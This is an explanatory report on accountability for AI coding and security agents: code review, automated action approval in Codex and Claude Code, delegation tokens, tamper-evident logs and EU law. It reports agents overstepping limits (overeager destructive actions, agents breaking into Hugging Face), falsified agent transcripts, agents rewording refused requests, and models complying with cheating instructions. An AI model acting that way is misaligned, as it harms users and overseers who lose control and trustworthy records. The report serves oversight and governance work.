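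Human review did not keep up at this company, which had unlimited AI budgets and a public target. Data from elsewhere suggest a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of pull requests made without AI and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those made with it. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people made with AI closed without explicit review.

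The main evidence that less human review did no harm is that reverts, which undo earlier changes, did not rise as a share of all pull requests. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because engineers would have had to undo many more changes if AI reviewers had approved a lot of obviously broken code.

But a steady share of a growing total still means more bad changes. If 2% of pull requests are reverts, engineers undo 20 changes in 1,000 pull requests and 62 in 3,100, and the people on call have to deal with all of them. At this company, reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8.

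A revert also happens only after someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. Engineers with AI agents may find it easier to write a fix instead. Bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They did find that within two weeks of an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. Neither reverts nor follow-up bug fixes would reveal a security flaw that nobody has found yet, or working code that nobody at the company understands.

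He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go live without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. The payroll company could let AI approve a change to the colours of its help page but still require a person to review changes to the overtime calculation.

### Approving actions before they run

Coding agents used to ask their users for permission many times a day. Users got tired of this and approved nearly everything, wrote rules that allowed whole classes of commands, or turned the requests off. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer a model that answers the requests in the user's place.

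In OpenAI's Codex, the agent works inside a sandbox and must request approval before acting outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), describes a separate agent that judges each request. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes that requests to control an app on the user's computer still go to the user.

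Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews every action Claude Code proposes in that mode, unless the action is on a list of harmless ones or only edits files in the project. The model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive argument can't sway the verdict. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised unless the user's words cover it. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the model should refuse, because the job might belong to somebody else.

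| | Codex auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewing model considers | The user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact | The user's messages and the agent's actions, under a written policy |
| What it should refuse | Leaking private data, hunting for credentials, weakening security, irreversible damage | Much the same, plus skipping safeguards on shared systems |
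| Acceptable actions refused | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
| Overeager actions missed | 9.7% of synthetic cases | 17% of 52 real cases |
| Response to repeated refusals | Stops the session | Asks a person after three in a row or 20 in total |

An action is overeager if the agent, trying to finish the task, goes further than the user wanted. The two miss rates come from different tests, so they do not show which product is better. Anthropic's test had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

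In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request doesn't authorise overwriting its history. Judging what a user has authorised seems to be harder for the model than recognising a destructive command. Anthropic has since told the model never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants one of these actions has to run it personally or leave auto mode, so a person still makes the decision.

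Human approval is a low baseline for judging AI reviewers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests. They stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed, so both checks together would have stopped 943. The share that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests.

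The testers were not working on their own projects, so people guarding their own database might do better. Anthropic also wanted to make auto mode the default, which it began doing on 14 August. Its evidence from real use also favours auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret, however, because users choose their mode and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

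People seem to take more care over larger decisions. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests asking people to approve plans and a few serious actions, and leaving routine commands to the model. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

When a user clicked "approve", the record at least linked a person to the action. If auto mode lets an agent delete payroll records, the user may never have seen the command. The payroll company's administrator can turn auto mode off for everyone, so they should be able to explain why it was on for that system. Anthropic, which chose the default and knows the miss rate, should have to explain why it considered that rate acceptable.

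### Auto-review on the July records

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran without auto-review. OpenAI later tested auto-review on a set of the recorded runs and reports that, in these preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

If auto-review had been on, repeated refusals might have ended some of these sessions early, since Codex stops after several. But OpenAI does not give the number of runs, explain how it chose them or define a dangerous action. "Most" also allows for serious misses, because a single successful action can steal a credential.

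As with replayed outages, old records can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. They might have given up or tried something else that auto-review would have allowed. In normal use, auto-review judges only requests to act outside the sandbox, and OpenAI does not say whether every flagged action would have led to such a request. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review does not guarantee security and isn't designed to catch a model that hides its intentions.

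OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for this test either. Since ExploitGym is a hacking test, a reviewer that flagged every attack would catch all the dangerous actions but also make the evaluation impossible. To be useful there, auto-review would have to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else.

### The Linux kernel's sign-off

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, has a stricter rule about who may vouch for code. Under its documentation on AI coding assistants, contributors may use these tools and should add an "Assisted-by" line that names the model. Only a person, not an AI agent, may add the "Signed-off-by" line that every patch needs. That person takes responsibility for reviewing the AI-written code, for its licensing and for the contribution as a whole.

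The signature certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the project adopted in 2004 after the software company SCO claimed that Linux contained its code. The signer declares that they wrote at least part of the patch and have the right to submit it, that it builds on earlier work whose licence allows them to submit it, or that they are passing on unchanged a patch that someone else certified. They also agree that their name and contribution will stay on a public record indefinitely.

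The certificate certifies where the code came from, not that it works. The duty to review the code comes from the policy on AI assistants. Even the statement about origin is a serious commitment for AI-written code, because the signer may not easily be able to tell whether the model reproduced someone else's work.

This arrangement fits Bovens's definition of accountability well. A named person has to justify the patch to the maintainers, who can question it, reject it and distrust the contributor's next one. The rule doesn't ensure that the signer has read the code, but the signer is less likely than Elish's operators to become a moral crumple zone, because a contributor who doesn't understand a patch can choose not to submit it. An engineer whose employer has set a target of twice as many pull requests is less free to hold a patch back.

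### Whether two instances count as two parties

Separation of duties is harder to judge when copies of one model do every step. Suppose one instance writes the payroll company's new overtime calculation, another reviews it and a third releases it. Each has its own account, so the records list three actors.

The second instance is somewhat useful for catching mistakes because it starts without the writer's assumptions, and finding a fault in code often takes less work than writing the code correctly. At OpenAI, where the same underlying model writes and reviews code, Trębacz and colleagues found that authors changed the code after 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by humans. They conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on its own model's code.

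They also found that when they limited how long the reviewer could think, it caught a smaller share of the known bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code. The test contained only bugs that people had already identified, so it could not reveal bugs that both people and the model had missed. As with AI monitors, related models tend to make the same errors.

Separation of duties also deters fraud because a dishonest employee has to persuade a colleague, who could lose their job by agreeing. A second instance of a model has no job to lose, and if one engineer controls both instances' instructions, that engineer is in effect the only party. The second instance can therefore add a check, but it shouldn't count as a second party. A reviewer from a competing vendor would also be a tool of whoever configured it.

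Counting the people who control each step makes more sense. At the payroll company, the engineer who gave the agent the task should count as the author, and so should not be the only human approver. Someone else should own the reviewer's instructions and risk thresholds, and the engineer should not be able to change them alone. Similarly, at Anthropic, a human owner must approve every change to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the product gives the model. The agent that releases the code should accept only versions that passed the required review.

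### What auditors accept as review

Service providers such as the payroll company often commission a SOC 2 report to reassure customers. SOC 2, an audit standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes to its systems. The company describes its controls, and the auditor checks whether they are suitable. In the fuller version of the audit, the auditor also checks whether they worked over a period of months. For code review, an auditor usually looks at the settings that prevent unapproved merges, then checks a sample of changes to confirm that someone other than the author approved each one before release.

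The requirement to approve changes doesn't specify that a human must read every line. If the payroll company has promised that a colleague reviews every change, a change that only an AI approved is a failure of that control. If it has declared that AI approves low-risk changes and people approve the rest, the auditor can test that instead. Good evidence would include the written policy, the name of the person who set the low-risk threshold, the version of the model, and results from tests with planted bugs. The auditor decides whether this is enough, and customers who read the report may judge differently.

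Auditors can give human approval more credit than it deserves. At the April 2026 rates for the company that He and colleagues studied, a sample of 25 pull requests would include about 17 with a human review but only about five with a written comment from a reviewer. An auditor would probably count the approvals without comments as evidence of review, although they don't show that anyone read the code.

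Rules on financial reporting are harder to reconcile with AI approval. The American Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) requires managers of listed companies to assess the controls behind their accounts, including controls over changes to accounting software. At larger companies, an outside auditor must examine these controls too. The auditing standard requires auditors to check whether the person performing a control has the authority and competence to do it well. A model might be judged competent, but someone at the company has to give it authority, and the auditor can interview that person.

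Auditors may rely on earlier tests of some fully automated controls if they can confirm that the program has not changed. This approach works poorly for an AI reviewer, because its vendor may replace the model several times a year and the same model can give different answers to the same question. The company would have to repeat its tests after each update and keep the results.

According to Adams and colleagues, Meta doesn't allow human-written changes to use RADAR's automatic review in areas that need human judgement, including code within the scope of SOX. An auditor would want to see the same exclusion for changes that agents write.

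## Records of delegation between people and agents

A pull request usually records who approved a code change. When agents act on live systems and pass work to one another, the record is often much less complete. Judging what happened then depends on the audit trail, the records an outsider can use to reconstruct who did what, when and on whose authority.

Suppose that after the breach, the payroll company's head of security signs a policy that lets the triage agent have infected web servers isolated at night. Isolating any other server still requires an analyst's approval. On the night before payday, the triage agent finds signs of malware on a web server and asks another agent, which carries out responses, to isolate it. The response agent sends the command to the cloud service that hosts the company's machines. The payroll server goes offline, and the infected web server keeps running.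 The cloud service's log contains one relevant line:

`01:50:08  svc-security  isolate  pay-03  success`

The name svc-security belongs to a service account, an account for programs rather than for a particular person. Both agents use it, as do a backup script and four engineers who know the password. The line shows when pay-03 went offline, but any of the seven could have sent the command. If one of the engineers was on call that night, people would probably suspect that engineer first.

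Giving the agents an employee's account would not have helped. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that services often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it.

### Naming both the agent and its principal

OAuth is the usual standard for giving a program limited access to a service without giving it anyone's password. The program receives a token, a piece of data that is usually signed, and presents it with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693, January 2020) extends OAuth to let a program trade one token for another before it calls the next service. It also defines an "act" claim, which lets the new token identify the acting party as well as the principal it acts for.

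At the payroll company, the exchange would work like this:

1. The triage agent holds a token with the head of security as its subject and the triage agent in its "act" claim. It passes this token to the response agent along with its request.
2. The response agent sends the token to the company's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, together with another token that proves its own identity. It asks for access to the cloud service.
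3. The authorisation server checks both tokens and decides whether the response agent may act for the head of security. The original token can help by listing an approved actor in a "may_act" claim.
4. The server issues a new token, and the response agent presents it to the cloud service.

In simplified form, the new token contains this:

```
{
  "sub": "head-of-security",
  "act": {
    "sub": "response-agent",
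    "act": { "sub": "triage-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "cloud-service",
  "scope": "isolate-any-server",
  "exp": "01:55"
}
```

The top "sub" identifies the principal. The outer "act" identifies the agent now acting, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. The last three lines give the service where the token works, what it permits and when it expires. If the cloud service logs these fields, investigators can narrow the seven suspects to one agent and trace the delegation back to a person.

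A company can follow the standard and still not get this record, because the token that proves the agent's identity is optional. Without that token, the service can't distinguish the agent from its principal, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. The log would then show that the payroll server was isolated by the head of security, who was asleep at the time. That is arguably worse than an entry naming svc-security.

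The earlier links are also weaker evidence than the latest one. Jones and colleagues treat previous actors as information only, and the cloud service must ignore them when it decides whether to allow a request. In the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) adds that the issuer of the latest token may not have authenticated the earlier actors. The authorisation server checked the response agent's name but may have passed on the triage agent's name without checking it.

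The record of delegation can also break at the last step. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. The agent identifies itself to a tool server, which then makes its own request to the service. In October 2025, South found that this onward request often relied on custom arrangements. If the tool server uses a single key for everyone, the cloud service's log can't show who was behind each request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with agents that a company never registered. The services they use may receive only a generic key, so nobody can trace the action to its source.

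### Narrowing and withdrawing authority

The token above would let the response agent isolate any server, although the policy covers only web servers. If the token had matched the policy, the cloud service would have refused the command for pay-03.

Tomašev and colleagues want authority to shrink at every step of a delegation chain. An agent that delegates part of a task should pass on only the permissions that part needs, and a separate rule should limit which permissions it may grant. For example, the head of security might allow the triage agent to read security logs and have any web server isolated. The triage agent would then pass on only the right to isolate one server within five minutes.

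RFC 8693 permits narrowing delegated rights but doesn't require it. A token grants every requested right at every requested service, so a careless request can give an agent more access than it needs. Suppose an agent needs to read logs on both the office and payroll systems, but to isolate servers only on the office systems. If it requests both rights at both services in one token, it will also be able to isolate payroll servers, so it should request two tokens instead.

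Some token designs let the holder narrow a token's permissions before passing it on. With a macaroon, the holder can add conditions, such as "only web-07", but can't remove any. Surapani and colleagues caution that this works only if the service that checks the token understands the conditions. Ordinary OAuth scopes are also coarse. A permission to read files doesn't specify which files the task concerns or when the task is over.

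Tokens need an expiry time or a means of cancellation, as well as limits on what they allow. An exchange under RFC 8693 creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the first does not automatically cancel the second. If the head of security withdrew the policy at 01:51, a token issued a minute earlier would keep working until it expired, unless the company had built a way to cancel it too.

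Short token lifetimes limit the damage an agent can do after someone withdraws its authority, but it can still make many requests before its token expires. At five requests a second, it could make 18,000 if the token lasted another hour, or 300 if it lasted another minute. A token good for ten uses would allow at most ten. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes work by Parakhin that makes this argument formally and reports a 120-fold reduction in unauthorised operations from limiting tokens by uses instead of time. Neither limit would have kept pay-03 online, since it went offline after a single request.

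When a company retires an agent, it also has to decide what to do with the agent's identity. South recommends deleting the identity permanently from all systems so that an intruder can't revive it. Surapani and colleagues prefer to keep a retired identity on file so that people reading old log entries can still look it up. A company can meet both aims by removing every permission and keeping a record of which agent the name belonged to, which model it ran on and who owned it.

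### Joining the entries into one record

The "act" claim identifies the agents but doesn't show which of the night's alerts led to the isolation. The company also needs a shared workflow identifier to record that link. This is a reference number that a system creates when the alert arrives and that every later request carries. Web services already pass such identifiers to one another, for example under the W3C's Trace Context standard. The software between agents should attach the number, because an agent might copy the wrong one or leave it out.

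An identifier groups entries without explaining them. As Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, point out, a typical record of a run shows what each step did but not what it relied on. If each entry also includes its basis, the night looks like this:

| Time | Who acted | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Head of security | Signed the policy on web servers | Authority of the post |
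| 01:47:10 | Detection rule | Raised an alert about address 10.0.4.17 | Network traffic |
| 01:49:32 | Triage agent | Asked for the isolation of "the server at 10.0.4.17" | The alert and the policy |
| 01:50:05 | Response agent | Looked up the address and found pay-03 | A server inventory from 20 February |
| 01:50:07 | Authorisation server | Issued a token to isolate any server | The triage agent's token |
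| 01:50:08 | Cloud service | Isolated pay-03 | The response agent's token |

The address had belonged to pay-03 until a migration reassigned it to a web server. The triage agent was right about the malware, but the response agent used an outdated inventory, and the token allowed actions that the policy did not. The board can now question the people who maintained the inventory and configured the tokens. It can also ask the head of security why agents could isolate servers when nobody had checked the inventory or the tokens.

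The policy requires an analyst's approval to act on anything other than a web server. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell whether an analyst approved the isolation of pay-03, no matter how many entries the log has. Nian and colleagues call such a policy undecidable from the record. Explicitly logging the absence of an approval helps, because a blank could mean either that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval.

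Refused attempts belong in the record too. If the cloud service had rejected the response agent's first request and the agent had reworded it until the service accepted it, the successful request alone would not show that anything was wrong.

### Tamper-evident logs

People who must account for their actions may also be able to edit the log of those actions. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. For each new entry, a hash function computes a short fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint.

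In a toy version of the fingerprint chain, each entry is a server number and the starting fingerprint is 0. Each new fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the server number, and dividing by 97.

| Entry | Original server | Fingerprint | After someone edits entry 2 | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 87 | 7 | 91 |
| 3 | 25 | 52 | 25 | 80 |

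Changing server 3 to server 7 in the second entry also changes the last fingerprint, from 52 to 80. An outsider who wrote down 52 can detect the edit without having kept a copy of the log. This toy rule is easy to cheat by adjusting another entry to compensate. A working log uses a function such as SHA-256, which is designed to make it infeasible to find a compensating change.

Someone with full control of the log can still rewrite an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it, so the company needs to regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone who can't edit the log, such as an outside auditor. The company can also sign entries digitally, but it has to keep the signing key where the agents can't reach it, or an agent that takes over the logging system could sign its own version of the entries. Nian and colleagues grade protection on four levels: none, logs that only allow additions,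 hash chains, and signatures that a third party can check.

Even the highest level of protection doesn't prove that an entry was true when written. If the response agent had falsely reported "isolated web-07", the chain would have preserved the false statement. The falsified transcripts that METR found at OpenAI had the same weakness. An action that no system logged also leaves no gap in the chain. If the company begins signing an old log today, the signature doesn't rule out earlier changes, as Nian and colleagues note.

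Comparing two logs helps, as in Hugging Face's investigation. If the agent's log shows web-07 and the cloud service's log shows pay-03, an investigator at least knows that one of them is wrong.

### How much of a chain survives

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a log preserves responsibility. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain, from the agent that acted back to the original principal. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links recovered, counting from the agent that acted and stopping at the first missing link. Here they are for five invented actions at the payroll company:

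| Action | True chain | Links found in the log | Depth recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate pay-03 | Response agent, triage agent, head of security | All | 3 of 3 |
| Read the alert log | Triage agent, head of security | All | 2 of 2 |
| Block an address | Response agent, triage agent, head of security | Response agent, head of security | 1 of 3 |
| Disable an account | Response agent, investigation agent, triage agent, head of security | All but the head of security | 3 of 4 |
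| Restart a server | Response agent, on-call engineer | None (svc-security) | 0 of 2 |

The auditor recovers the whole chain for two of the five actions, so completeness is 40%. The average recovered depth is (3 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 0) ÷ 5 = 1.8 links, while the true chains average 2.8.

Depth alone can mislead. Disabling the account scores higher than reading the alert log, yet nobody can tell which person authorised disabling it. The original principal is always the last link, so a chain that is cut short loses the person first. Completeness is therefore the better measure for a board, while depth can help engineers find where chains break. The counting rule is harsh on the blocked address, which scores only one link because the triage agent is missing from the log, even though the log identifies the agent and the person on either side of it.

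Completeness also gives every action the same weight, so a company could reach 99% by recording harmless lookups well and server shutdowns badly. It would be better to report the figure separately for actions that could do serious harm. Calculating either measure requires knowing the true delegation chains, so in practice a company would have to run test actions whose origin it already knows, much as a SOC plants alerts.

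Some incidents also don't follow a chain. On the message board that OpenAI's agents used, hundreds of agents influenced one another. For such cases, Nian and colleagues suggest recovering the relevant part of the network of influences, which is much harder than reading nested names from a token.

### The experiments in *Auditable Agents*

Nian and colleagues don't report either measure for any system. Their experiments test separate parts of the problem, all with tools they built themselves, and they acknowledge that they have not done a complete audit of a working system.

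One security scanner checked the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and produced 617 findings, 269 of which it rated critical. Nearly two thirds of the findings concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it. These are security weaknesses rather than gaps in the logs, although a log of unchecked inputs is hard to trust. The count may be inflated, because a later version of the scanner produced 680 findings on another project, OpenClaw, and automatic sorting marked 615 of them as likely false alarms.

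Another tool, Aegis, checks each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. With only 48 attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 6%. Aegis typically added 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible beside the seconds a language model takes to respond, so speed is a weak reason not to keep protected records. But Aegis records only the agent that acted and its session, not the full chain of delegation behind it. On the night of the outage, it would have identified the response agent but probably not the head of security.

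The last experiment tested what investigators can recover when the logs are gone. The team slightly altered how each agent chose its words, in a pattern that someone with the right key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens (roughly, words) to the correct agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, this fell to 21% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for rival methods. A random guess among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so this result is weak evidence unless the test was scored more strictly than a simple choice among agents, which the rival methods' low scores suggest it may have been.

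This method could help with a disputed report that several agents wrote. It would be of little use in the payroll server case, where the harmful output was a short command. It also identifies only who wrote a passage, not who authorised it.

### Liability firebreaks

A fully recorded chain of delegation can still be too long for anyone in it to feel responsible. The head of security can't be expected to check an agent that another agent recruited. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points fixed in advance by contract at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority.

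The first choice resembles a building contractor's responsibility to the client for a subcontractor's work. Unlike the contractor, an AI agent has no assets, insurance or licence to lose, so the payroll company could collect nothing from the triage agent if it accepted liability for the response agent's actions.

Tomašev and colleagues partly address this elsewhere in the paper. They suggest that an agent put up a financial stake before it starts work. A neutral party holds the stake, and the agent forfeits it if the work proves faulty. But somebody has to provide the money. If a lost payday costs the payroll company $300,000 and the stake is $1,000, the company still bears $299,000 of the loss. A stake large enough to cover the worst case would tie up $300,000 each time an agent had to isolate a server.

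In the example, both agents belong to the payroll company, so if one were liable to the other, the company would only be paying itself. A firebreak makes more sense if an outside provider runs the response agent. The provider could promise to cover all losses further down the chain, and an insurer could back the promise. Such a firebreak is a contract between organisations, and the record should identify the organisation that accepted the liability.

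Stopping to ask works even though the agent owns nothing, because it returns the decision to a person. However, that person may be asleep. South describes a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which sends a request to someone's phone while the agent continues other work.

Since people tend to approve frequent requests by reflex, the payroll company should put firebreaks only where a mistake would do serious harm. A good place for one is the point where the response agent finds that its target is a payroll server. The request should name the target, because "Isolate pay-03, which runs tomorrow's payroll?" might well have exposed the mistake, while "Isolate the infected server?" is easy to approve without thinking.

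### What the principal meant

Suppose the policy had read "stop infections spreading, and keep disruption low". An auditor with a perfect log could recover every word of it and still not know whether the head of security wanted agents to isolate payroll servers. Surapani and colleagues observe that an instruction such as "triage these tickets" expresses a goal, and the agent has to infer the permitted steps. Nian and colleagues' framework covers only rules that a machine can check, so an auditor couldn't use it to answer a question like this either.

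Instructions can be vague because nobody can foresee every case, or because vagueness suits a principal who wants a result without having to ask for the means. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the method to a machine.

Participants rolled a die ten times and earned one cent for each point reported, so a roll of six was worth six cents. An honest participant would earn about 35 cents on average, and one who always reported a six would earn 60. In the first study, the researchers assigned 597 people at random to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. In the second, 801 people took part, and those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did. The honesty rates were nearly the same in both studies:

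| How the rolls were reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By the participant | About 95% |
| By a machine, with a written rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By a machine trained on example data that the participant chose | About 50% |
| By a machine with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" can hardly deny having asked for a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can get a false report without explicitly asking for one. Köbis and colleagues attribute the difference in honesty between the two methods to the dial making it morally easier to cheat. They had not expected honesty to fall from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules, which suggests that delegation itself makes some people more willing to cheat.

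Another study examined written instructions, which are closer to how people direct AI agents today. By participants' own classification, about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. Participants asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked other people. The vagueness of a goal therefore seems to affect cheating more than whether an AI carries it out.

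When instructed to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human agents were far more likely to refuse, even though they earned more by complying. The most effective safeguard tested was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the instruction. These models are now old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

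A manager who sets an agent the goal of closing as many alerts as possible is making a similar choice, though a die-roll task with a few cents at stake is very different from running a security team. The log would record the goal, the manager's name and every alert the agent closed, but the manager could still claim, sincerely or not, that nobody had asked the agent to ignore attacks.

Better records can make such a defence harder. Before an agent starts work, the company could ask the principal to decide a few difficult cases, such as an infected payroll server on the night before payday, and store the decisions with the policy. A forum could then compare what the agent did with what the principal had approved. The principal would also have to think about the cases, which may be the greater benefit.

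### Privacy and storage

Storage is the smaller cost, and most companies could afford to keep both the log entries and everything the agents read. Suppose the payroll company's agents handle 10,000 alerts a day and each alert produces 50 log entries of two kilobytes. Those entries would take up one gigabyte a day. Keeping everything the agents read, at perhaps 0.8 megabytes an alert, would add eight gigabytes a day, or about three terabytes a year.

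The greater problem is that a log may have to include employees' emails, bank details or passwords to show what an agent relied on, which makes the log worth stealing. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with data-protection rules such as the European Union's GDPR, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. They mention redaction and controlled access but don't establish whether a redacted record is still good enough for an audit.

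One compromise is to put only fingerprints in the permanent chain and keep the sensitive text in a separate store that few people can open. The company can then delete the text later without breaking the chain. It should add a random value to each text before taking the fingerprint, because otherwise someone could recover a salary, for example, by trying every plausible figure. Once the text is deleted, nobody can learn from the fingerprint what the agent read, so the company has to consider likely disputes when it sets a deletion date, and keep the text for any minimum period the law requires.

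Tokens also carry personal data to other companies. Jones and colleagues advise including as little of it as possible and allow a pseudonym in place of a name. The cloud service doesn't need to know who the head of security is, but the payroll company does, so it has to keep a record of who held the post on each date.

### Standards in late 2026

The standards for controlling one agent inside one company were much further along than those for preserving a chain between several.

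| Standard or proposal | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Records the agent and its principal in a token | Published as a proposed standard in 2020 |
| OAuth 2.1 with MCP | Controls an agent's access to a tool server | MCP's developers had adopted it by October 2025 |
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program a short-lived identity | Available, but depends on control of the infrastructure |
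| SCIM extension for agents | Creates and removes agents' accounts across systems | Experimental in October 2025 |
| OAuth Actor Profile | Makes "act" claims consistent and can label an actor as an AI agent | Draft from April 2026, due to lapse on 1 November unless renewed |
| Verifiable actor chains | Sets rules for preserving and checking a whole chain | Draft from June 2026, valid until 17 December |

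*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) argues that RFC 8693 allows nested actors but lacks common rules for extending, disclosing and validating the chain from one exchange to the next. Some of its six proposed versions reveal only part of the chain, which would suit a provider that doesn't want customers to know its suppliers. Drafts like these may be replaced or abandoned, so a company that builds on one may have to rebuild later.

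Microsoft, Okta and other vendors sell identity systems for agents, but South found in 2025 that these worked poorly with one another. Surapani and colleagues reviewed work up to mid-2026 and found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within the authority that person had delegated, and contest it afterwards.

If the payroll company owned all the agents and servers involved, it could build most of its record with published standards. If a provider ran the triage agent and a third company ran the cloud service, the three companies would have to agree on how to identify each agent and how much of the delegation chain to share. Even with McGuinness's profile, they would still have to agree privately on which agent may act for whom.

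## Who answers in law

An AI agent is not a legal person and can't owe a duty, file a report or pay damages, so the law places these obligations on companies and, more rarely, on individuals. Some duties apply before anything goes wrong, such as keeping logs and appointing someone who can intervene. Others, such as reporting, begin when a company learns of an incident. Liability comes later and usually depends on proof of what caused the harm. The payroll company could report its breach on time and still be liable for it. It could also break a rule on logs in a year when no attack occurred.

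### The EU's AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems, which it identifies mainly by their purpose. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work.

Article 12 requires the provider to build the system so that it automatically records events that help people spot risks and monitor how it runs. The Act lists the minimum contents of a log only for certain biometric systems. An agent's log could therefore satisfy Article 12 without recording on whose authority the agent acted.

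Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial missed nearly half of the malicious emails that the agent had marked harmless.

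Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and to suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the payroll company's agent were high-risk, the company would be unlikely to comply by assigning oversight to an analyst who arrives at nine, after the agent has already closed 400 alerts.

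The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report as soon as it finds a reasonably likely causal link between its system and the incident, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure, and the first report may be incomplete. A deployer that discovers an incident must tell the provider. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the deployer takes on the provider's duties if the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours. The provider may not change the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes until it has informed the authorities.

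All four articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved Articles 12, 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. It did not postpone Article 73, but that article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those uses also do not take effect until December 2027. The duty to report therefore seems to be in force without yet covering any system.

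Systems already on the market in December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that replaces the language model in its agent several times a year could lose the exemption quickly, depending on what counts as a significant change.

### Recital 55 and the triage agent

Most triage agents will probably never be high-risk under the EU AI Act. One category in Annex III covers safety components in critical infrastructure, such as digital networks and water or electricity supply, but Recital 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes".

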